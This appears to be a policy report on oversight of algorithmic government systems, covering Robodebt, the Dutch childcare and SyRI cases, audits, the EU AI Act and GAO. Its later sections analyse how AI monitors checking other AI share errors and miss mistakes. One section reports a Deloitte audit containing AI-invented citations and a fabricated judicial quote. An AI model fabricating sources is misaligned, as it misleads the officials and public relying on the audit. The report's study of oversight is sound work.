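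The model influenced which parents officials suspected, as the fraud ranking in the benefits office did, but the all-or-nothing repayments came from people's harsh reading of the law. Parents selected at random would have faced the same repayments. Better software would have spread the suspicion more fairly, but the repayments would still have been ruinous.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families far too harshly and recommended compensation. His first report was right, unlike his Australian counterpart's, but he could not compel the authority to pay. Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer inside the authority, had reached a similar conclusion in a memo that March. Her superiors set it aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

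The country's highest administrative court made matters worse by upholding the all-or-nothing reading for years. It abandoned that reading only in October 2019, after two news organisations, Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and a few persistent members of parliament had exposed the affair. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned a month later.

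The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021, almost a year after the cabinet fell. The fine was tiny compared with the billions of euros the government has set aside for compensation, and it only moved money between public accounts. The finding of discrimination probably mattered more to the parents than the fine did to the tax authority.

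### The SyRI ruling

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records on tax, benefits, housing, debts and much else to flag residents of selected neighbourhoods as possible fraudsters. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had warned in 2014 that the list of permitted data was so broad that it was hard to think of any personal information it excluded. The government went ahead and kept the indicators secret until a court struck the system down in 2020 (Mark and Morison, 2025, *Governing AI Decision‐Making*).

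Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the law behind SyRI, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life because outsiders could not check how the system reached its results. The judges did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. A court can therefore rule against an opaque system before anyone proves an injury, at least where the system processes personal data and the law lets campaign groups sue. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 parliament passed a new data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

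| System | Early warning | Independent body that let it continue | What stopped it | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government lawyers, December 2014 | Ombudsman, 2017 and 2019 | Legal aid test case, November 2019 | Over 4 years |
| Dutch childcare repayments | Tax authority lawyer and National Ombudsman, 2017 | Highest administrative court, until October 2019 | Press, members of parliament and a change of course by the court | At least 5 years |
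| SyRI | Council of State, 2014 | None, though the government ignored the advice | Lawsuit by civil society groups, February 2020 | About 5 years |

In both benefits cases, a government lawyer identified the problem more than two years before the practice stopped, and senior officials ignored or withheld the advice. In the Netherlands, many parents had already received wrongful demands when the lawyer identified the problem. The two cases support the argument that experienced staff are a check on the state, but they also show how little staff can do alone. A monitor would have found more by reading the departments' legal advice than by testing their software.

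### Auditors who test before anyone complains

Ombudsmen and courts mostly wait for someone to object, but an auditor can choose what to examine. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is not a court despite its name, has gone further in examining algorithms than most auditors. Its members are appointed for life, so a minister who dislikes a report cannot replace them.

The Court of Audit published a framework for auditing algorithms in 2021. It covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics. In May 2022 the court reported on nine algorithms it had audited using the framework. All nine affected citizens or businesses, and they included one that helped assess housing benefit and one the police used to predict where crimes would occur. Only three met all the basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their system for bias.

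The audit covered only nine deliberately chosen systems, so it cannot establish how common such failures are across the government. It also did not show that the six failures had harmed people, because it tested whether organisations had their algorithms under control. That focus is a strength for this report's purposes, because an audit of control can find a problem before it harms anyone and comes closer to measuring delegation than anything the Australian Ombudsman did.

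The Court of Audit's follow-up in October 2024 was less encouraging. It counted 433 AI systems that government organisations were using or trying out. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used. Mark and Morison note that only 5% of the reported systems appeared in the public register. It is hard to blame this under-reporting on a lack of warning, since a scandal had already brought down the Dutch government and ministers had promised openness about algorithms.

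The audits also missed another failure. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that the student finance agency was disproportionately accusing students with a migration background of cheating on their housing grants. Since 2012 the agency had used a simple risk profile based on factors such as the type of education and the distance from the parents' home, but not ethnic origin. The education minister apologised in 2024, and the government promised to repay more than 10,000 students. Auditors can examine only a few systems a year, so the journalists' sources usefully supplemented their work.

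### Who supervises governments under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to public bodies as well as companies. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including AI that helps to decide who qualifies for essential public benefits, and AI for policing, border control and the courts. These systems need documentation, logs and effective human oversight. The Act exempts AI that does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only carries out a preparatory task, unless it profiles individuals. This exemption will raise the same arguments as the American principal basis test.

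*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes enforcement as divided between EU bodies and national institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions, while an authority chosen by a country's own government or parliament supervises its ministries.

| | EU institutions | National police, border and justice systems | National benefits systems |
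|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | European Data Protection Supervisor | Data protection authority, or a body with equivalent guarantees | Any authority the country designates |
| Independence required | Five-year term, and only the EU's highest court can dismiss | No outside instructions, and dismissal only for serious misconduct or unfitness | A general duty to act independently and impartially |
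| Maximum fine | €1.5 million for banned practices, €750,000 for most other breaches | Each country decides | Each country decides |

The weak point is in the last column, because the Act does not require the supervisor of benefits systems to have a fixed term or protection from dismissal. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal both concerned benefits. A country can give the job to its data protection authority, which has both safeguards, or to an agency close to the government. Spain's AI supervision agency, for instance, is attached to the ministry responsible for digital policy and the civil service. If one of the ministry's programmes broke the law, an official at the agency would have to tell the ministry's leaders.

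Fines for public bodies are also modest. A company that uses a banned form of AI risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but countries may exempt their own public bodies from fines. The public would bear the cost of fining these bodies, as with American water utilities, so an order to stop using the system would be a more serious threat.

Lawmakers can override even a well-protected authority, as they did with the European Data Protection Supervisor. The European Parliament and the member states' governments appoint the supervisor jointly, although the Commission, which the supervisor oversees, draws up the list of candidates. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete large amounts of data about people with no established link to crime. Within six months, lawmakers had changed Europol's rules so that it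 could keep much of the older data. The supervisor challenged the change in court, but the judges ruled that he was not entitled to bring the case. Congress similarly overrode the Tennessee Valley Authority's regulators by exempting its dam.

The Act has produced little evidence of its own so far. Its main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Prabhakar and colleagues report that a new regulation has revised the schedule for several of them. The Commission had proposed postponing the duties for uses such as benefits and policing until December 2027 at the latest. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. Mark and Morison see a general softening of AI regulation since 2024 in the EU, the United States and China, as governments put innovation ahead of precaution. Governments also benefit more directly from delay,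 because the rules would restrict their own use of AI.

### When nobody is wronged

Each of these bodies looks mainly for a particular kind of problem. Courts need a breach of law and usually a claimant. Ombudsmen look for unfair treatment, data protection authorities for misuse of personal data, and auditors for waste or poor control. An unlawful debt notice fits several of these categories, but a gradual loss of human influence may not fit any.

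Suppose a health ministry divides €20 billion a year among 200 local health services. For decades, twelve officials maintained a formula with thirty factors, such as the age of the population. An AI system now proposes a formula with thousands of weights and revises it every three months, using anonymous statistics. Waiting times fall everywhere, and no area gets less money than before. The minister has the legal power to set the formula and signs each revision, which comes with a clear explanation drafted by the AI.

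Six years later the twelve officials have left. A new government takes office after promising voters to move money from hospitals to preventive care. The minister asks what the formula currently assumes about prevention, and nobody in the ministry knows. The ministry's staff get a new version from the AI, but they cannot tell whether it does what the voters were promised.

The ombudsman has no complaint to investigate because patients are better off, and the data protection authority has no role because the system uses no personal data. The AI Act's high-risk list covers decisions about whether individuals qualify for benefits, but not the division of a national budget among regions. The body that the Australian Royal Commission recommended would test for fairness, bias and ease of use, and the formula might well pass.

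A court would come closer if someone sued. In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, acting as a court, ruled on software that calculated how much nitrogen pollution from farms and other projects would reach protected nature areas. It required the authorities to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations, so that opponents could challenge them. The case involved no personal data, but environmental groups sued because they believed the permits for these projects were damaging nature. A local health service whose budget has risen every year has no similar reason to sue. The ministry could also comply with such a ruling by publishing thousands of weights and the AI's explanation of them, even if none of its officials understood either.

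The public auditor has the best chance, because it needs no victim and can examine how an organisation controls its systems. A Dutch-style audit would probably criticise the ministry for relying on a model that its staff could not explain. But an auditor focused mainly on value for money would also have to report shorter waiting times at no extra cost, and Parliament might reasonably conclude that the ministry only needed better documentation.

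The old minister could ask twelve people, who could explain what a change to the formula would do and sometimes warn against it. The new minister has won an election and cannot establish whether the victory has changed anything. One can object that nothing has gone wrong, since few ministers could have explained the old formula, tax codes and pension rules baffled most officials long before AI, and voters may prefer shorter queues to a formula that somebody understands. If the AI carries out the promise correctly, voters do get what they wanted, but they depend on the AI for that, and their government would not notice if it stopped doing so.

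An auditor could measure this if its mandate allowed. It could give officials a set of changes, such as a 10% rise in the number of elderly people in one area or a doubling of the priority for prevention, and ask them to predict which areas would gain money and roughly how much. It would then run the changes through the system. Officials who understand the policy should predict the results much better than outsiders who have read only the published explanation. Running the same test on a few older policies made without AI would show how well officials understood policies before AI was involved.

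## Whether governments and their monitors need AI to oversee AI

An auditor who wants to test how well officials understand an AI-made budget formula needs software that can rerun the formula and staff who can use it. Many watchdogs will soon need similar tools and skills, because an AI-assisted department can produce far more text and decisions than people can read. Some researchers go further and argue that governments are adopting AI too slowly, and that the delay will reduce people's influence.

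### The adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government uses AI less than companies do and will probably fall further behind. A government in that position could not keep up with what companies and their AI systems were doing, let alone regulate them. If it waited until a crisis to automate, it would also have less time for testing and less bargaining power with suppliers.

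The argument that governments need AI to oversee AI concerns human influence as well as efficiency. People influence companies partly through the laws their governments make and enforce. If a regulator cannot follow what an AI company is doing, voters lose some of their influence over the company, even if officials still make every government decision without AI. Vaintrob adds that suppliers could exploit the government's dependence on them to evade oversight. A group within the government that has good AI could also outgrow the others without deliberately seeking power, because it could handle more work.

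Her evidence suggests that government already lags behind the private sector in using AI, but it isn't conclusive. Private-sector job advertisements were four times more likely than public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans do. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for civilian agencies. Job advertisements probably exaggerate the gap, because agencies buy much of their AI from contractors.

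Agencies have reported many more AI uses since then, but their inventories do not measure how fast companies adopted AI over the same period. The growth was uneven. Brookings found that large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each in 2025, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones.

The forecast that the gap will widen rests on scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems and a culture that rarely rewards officials for taking risks. Vaintrob also argues that if AI progress accelerates, a constant delay will produce a growing gap in capability. Whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured. If capability doubles every year, a government two years behind always has a quarter of the leaders' capability, although the absolute difference keeps growing. She accepts that the gap might not widen if progress stalled or if adoption became a top national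 priority. The White House has since pushed adoption hard, but agencies still start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI they will need.

Vaintrob wants the government to buy vetted systems faster, pay technical staff more, improve its data and build its capacity to test AI. She also wants qualified staff ready to take over when an automated system fails, and some separation between the officials who buy AI and those who regulate its makers. In case the government stays slow, she suggests preparing independent auditors who could stand in for it and emergency teams of experts who could join agencies in a crisis.

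She accepts that hasty adoption has serious risks. People who control the government's AI could use it to subvert democratic decisions, and agencies could deploy unreliable systems. Other countries might speed up their own automation in response. Greater reliance on AI could also weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, which adoption is supposed to strengthen.

DOGE illustrates both Vaintrob's argument and its risks. She listed DOGE and OMB among the civilian bodies that should adopt AI faster. DOGE's later use of SweetREX at HUD fitted her warning that an AI-equipped group could outgrow the rest of the government. The administration also cut the expertise she wanted it to build. In March 2026, GAO found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support or develop AI tools.

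The adoption gap argument makes a convincing case for regulators and watchdogs to use AI, but a much weaker one for letting AI decide benefit claims. A regulator can use AI tools to test a company's model and still leave every regulatory decision to officials, so it adopts AI while delegating very little. Some of Vaintrob's examples involve delegation, such as software that would help the Securities and Exchange Commission direct its enforcement and so influence which firms it pursues. Even so, a government can use much more AI without handing over many more decisions to it.

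### AI as an aid to scrutiny

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could also help outsiders check what agencies do. Since 1887 Congress has created expert agencies to handle problems, such as railway pricing, that courts and legislators could not manage. As agencies became more expert, outsiders found it harder to judge their work, so courts mostly checked whether an agency had followed the right procedure and given its reasons. The procedural requirements then grew. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

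Caputo wants to use AI to make this material easier to understand. An agency proposing a rule would publish a plain explanation and a chatbot that cited the document behind each answer. The owner of a small bakery could ask how the rule would affect her, and the software would help her turn a general complaint into an objection that the agency had to answer. Someone refused disability benefits would learn which evidence was missing instead of receiving a form letter. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions made a rule look worthwhile, and whether it would still look worthwhile under different ones.

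Much of this is possible with current models, and it would help with one of Kulveit and colleagues' concerns, that law could become too complex for citizens to use on their own. The danger is that the agency would run the chatbot that explained its own proposal, and Caputo recognises that it could play down the costs without lying. He suggests that OIRA or an independent body check a sample of the answers. An independent body would be better, since OIRA answers to the same president as most agencies. GAO or the Congressional Research Service could also run a separate tool for Congress.

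These tools are only as good as the records they can read. Caputo therefore proposes a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would record:

- whether the system advises or decides, and whether human reviewers actually use their discretion
- what data the system uses, how the agency tested it and how well it performed
- how the agency monitors the system and what it has changed
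- who is responsible for the system, and what the supplier's contract keeps secret.

If an update significantly changed outcomes, such as the share of claims approved, the agency would have to announce and explain it. Courts would treat an agency more favourably if it kept a good dossier and passed an independent audit, an approach Caputo calls "deference to audit". Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

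The dossier would probably do more for oversight than the chatbot, because even an excellent chatbot cannot answer questions about records that an agency withholds, and HUD has withheld many of SweetREX's prompts.

The weakest part of Caputo's proposal is its choice of auditor. He would combine agencies' internal audit units with GAO, inspectors general and a central reviewer, possibly inside OMB. He acknowledges that internal auditors may lack independence, but OMB also has a conflict of interest because it promotes AI. If courts defer to audits, a lenient auditor would also help a bad system survive a legal challenge.

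Caputo writes that his proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems under review. If the two grow at the same rate, he says, the dossier becomes another layer of paperwork. He expects audits to get cheaper because checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it. That is true of a citation, but checking whether a pollution rule is worth its cost may take as much judgment as writing the rule.

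### Which uses, and who was consulted

Sanders and Schneier think the number of AI uses matters less than the details of each one and whether the public had a say. The 2025 inventory includes 70 translation tools, up from 58 a year earlier. They argue that a border officer with a competent AI translator is better than one who cannot talk to the person in front of them, even though a human interpreter would pick up more. They are more worried by a system under development that would predict misconduct by new prisoners, though prisons have used statistical scores for decades. They also find it disturbing that the State Department has stopped using AI to forecast mass killings of civilians.

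They found that public consultation was usually missing. Of the sensitive uses they discuss, only the prison system came with any proposal for it. They recommend that agencies take public comments before a sensitive use begins and respond to them in substance. Washington DC and California have already used AI platforms to hold large public deliberations about AI in government.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that AI should spread power instead of concentrating it. They are fairly relaxed about a judge choosing an AI tool, but not about one company's product dominating the judiciary. A legislator who drafts a bill with a trustworthy AI may depend less on lobbyists. But legislators whose offices use AI mainly to write out what party leaders want give up power to those leaders.

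This is a better guide to individual systems than a preference for more or less AI. But a state could consult the public on every system, adopt only defensible ones and still end up needing very few of its people. Gradual disempowerment concerns the combined effect of all the systems, so a monitor would have to track that as well as each one.

### GAO automates too

If watchdogs follow this advice and use AI, someone has to check it. GAO, which the president cannot dismiss, already uses AI. Its website listed ten AI uses in March 2026, five of them in operation. One tool sorts large numbers of public comments by theme, which could help GAO audit how agencies review regulations. Another searches audits of organisations that spend federal money and predicts where the risks are. GAO was also close to finishing a generative AI tool for its staff.

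These tools help auditors, but they can also influence what auditors find. If an agency's AI groups public comments badly and GAO checks the result with similar software, both may overlook the same objection. A tool that predicts risk affects which organisations auditors examine, much as the benefits office's fraud ranking affects which claimants officers investigate.

GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, reserves critical decisions for people and says AI cannot replace site visits or conversations with the people involved. Auditors may use AI-generated content only if a person has reviewed it and it rests on sources that others can verify. GAO also requires disclosure but does not specify whether that means telling readers or only colleagues.

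GAO promises to hold itself to "the same high standards" as the agencies it audits, but it does not fully do so yet. It rates its own work on data and infrastructure, which includes these limits on AI content, at the lowest of three maturity levels. Its list of AI uses has a column for potential benefits but none for risks, error rates or how often staff reject an output. GAO's AI Council both suggests new uses and serves as the "key oversight body" for existing ones, which is a small version of the conflict of roles at OMB.

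None of this suggests that GAO is using AI badly. Its uses are modest, and outside auditors already review its quality controls every three years. But like the departments it audits, GAO faces pressure to do more with the same staff, and its independence from the president does not reduce that pressure.

### An audit with invented sources

An Australian review of automated welfare decisions shows how a promise of human review can fail. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consultancy Deloitte to examine a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) describes the work as an independent comparison of the system with policy, business rules and IT. In July 2025 Deloitte reported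 widespread problems.

The report also cited sources that did not exist. Rudge, an academic, noticed a book attributed to a law professor whose work he knew, on a subject outside her field. He said he instantly knew it was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret" (Fortune, 2025). He was more troubled by an invented quotation from a judge, because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was obeying the law (AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*).

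Deloitte corrected the report, agreed to refund part of its fee and maintained that its findings were unaffected. Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR published a further corrected version in February 2026.

Rudge, an outsider with the right knowledge, caught the invented references because publication made it possible to check the sources. Current models invent fewer references, and software can catch most of those that remain. If the AI had instead misread the penalty system's logs, Rudge could not have noticed without seeing them.

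### Why a second model may miss the same errors

An auditor could use one company's model to check another's. This works well if the two models make different mistakes, but evidence suggests that they often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that models' mistakes are becoming more alike just as people find them harder to spot.

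Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides by dividing the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is that correlation. For three judges, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, so the second and third models together added less than half a judge's worth of independent evidence.

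Suppose an AI auditor labels a million benefit decisions as sound or unsound and gets about 8% of them wrong. A second, equally accurate model labels the same decisions. If each model has an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both are wrong in a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of cases.

| Per million decisions | Unrelated errors (*ρ* = 0) | Shared errors (*ρ* = 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
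| First model wrong | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Second model disagrees, exposing the error | 73,600 | 32,400 |
| Both models wrong | 6,400 | 47,600 |

The second model would expose 92% of the first model's mistakes if their errors were unrelated, but it exposes about 40% when they share errors. The auditor then sees two models from different companies agreeing on 47,600 wrong labels.

Welfare decisions might produce a higher or lower correlation than the test questions did. Some apparent errors may be cases on which reasonable people disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and lists such disagreement as one possible reason.

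Mixing strong and weak models can give a panel of AI judges more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, openly available models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the 11-model panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of the three leading models from different companies.

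Caputo hopes that auditors will eventually be able to inspect a model's internal reasoning. That could make audits more accurate without making them more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models' written judgments with readings of their internal states. The share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% in the written judgments to 9.1% in the internal readings, but the models' errors were at least as correlated in the readings.

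### What 300 hand-checked cases can establish

Human auditors can expose shared errors by rechecking a random sample of the decisions on which the two models agree. They do not have to know in advance why the models fail. In the example above, a sample of 300 would contain about two wrong labels if the models' errors were unrelated, but about fifteen if the errors were shared.

A random sample can also put an upper limit on an automated audit's error rate. If the audit is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* is 1%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the auditor finds six errors, the best estimate is 2%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%.

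An auditor can use the same sample size for ten million decisions as for one million. Reviewing 300 cases at half an hour each takes 150 hours, or about a month's work for one person. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%, the auditor would need to review about 3,000 cases and find no errors.

These figures assume that the reviewers are always right. If they catch only half of the errors, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 2%, not 1%. Reviewers should decide each case before seeing the AI's answer, since people tend to follow AI advice even when it is wrong. The monitor also has to draw the sample itself, because a department that knew which cases were coming could fix them before the review.

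A random sample can easily miss a small group. Suppose the AI auditor reviews a million decisions and wrongly approves all 5,000 that concern claimants with a rare disability. A random sample of 300 decisions has a 22% chance of including none of those 5,000. The monitor could sample extra cases from groups it already worries about, but it may not have thought of this group.

A monitor can measure errors without AI, but it probably needs AI to find most of the people affected. A sample can establish that an automated audit fails 2% of the time, but it leaves nearly all of the affected claimants unidentified. Having AI check every decision, as Caputo proposes, could find many of them, and most cases would otherwise go unchecked.

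A monitor that uses AI may itself need monitoring, but this chain can end with a sample of cases checked by hand, provided that the monitor keeps people who can decide a case without AI. Auditors who have read only AI summaries for five years may no longer be able to do this, and adding a second monitor whose auditors also rely on AI summaries would not help.

Rival monitors are most useful when they rely on different evidence. GAO, a university and a legal aid group might all use the same few companies' models and overlook the same problem. But the university could recheck GAO's sample, and the legal aid group would hear from claimants whose cases no model had flagged. GAO's insistence on site visits is valuable for the same reason. An auditor who watches a benefits officer at work can see whether the officer opens the file.

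Rivals also need to know what GAO did. GAO could publish its prompts and the results of its hand checks after an audit ends, when departments can no longer tailor their records to it. GAO's strategy provides for an annual report on what it has learned from using AI, but that report goes to GAO's own technology board.
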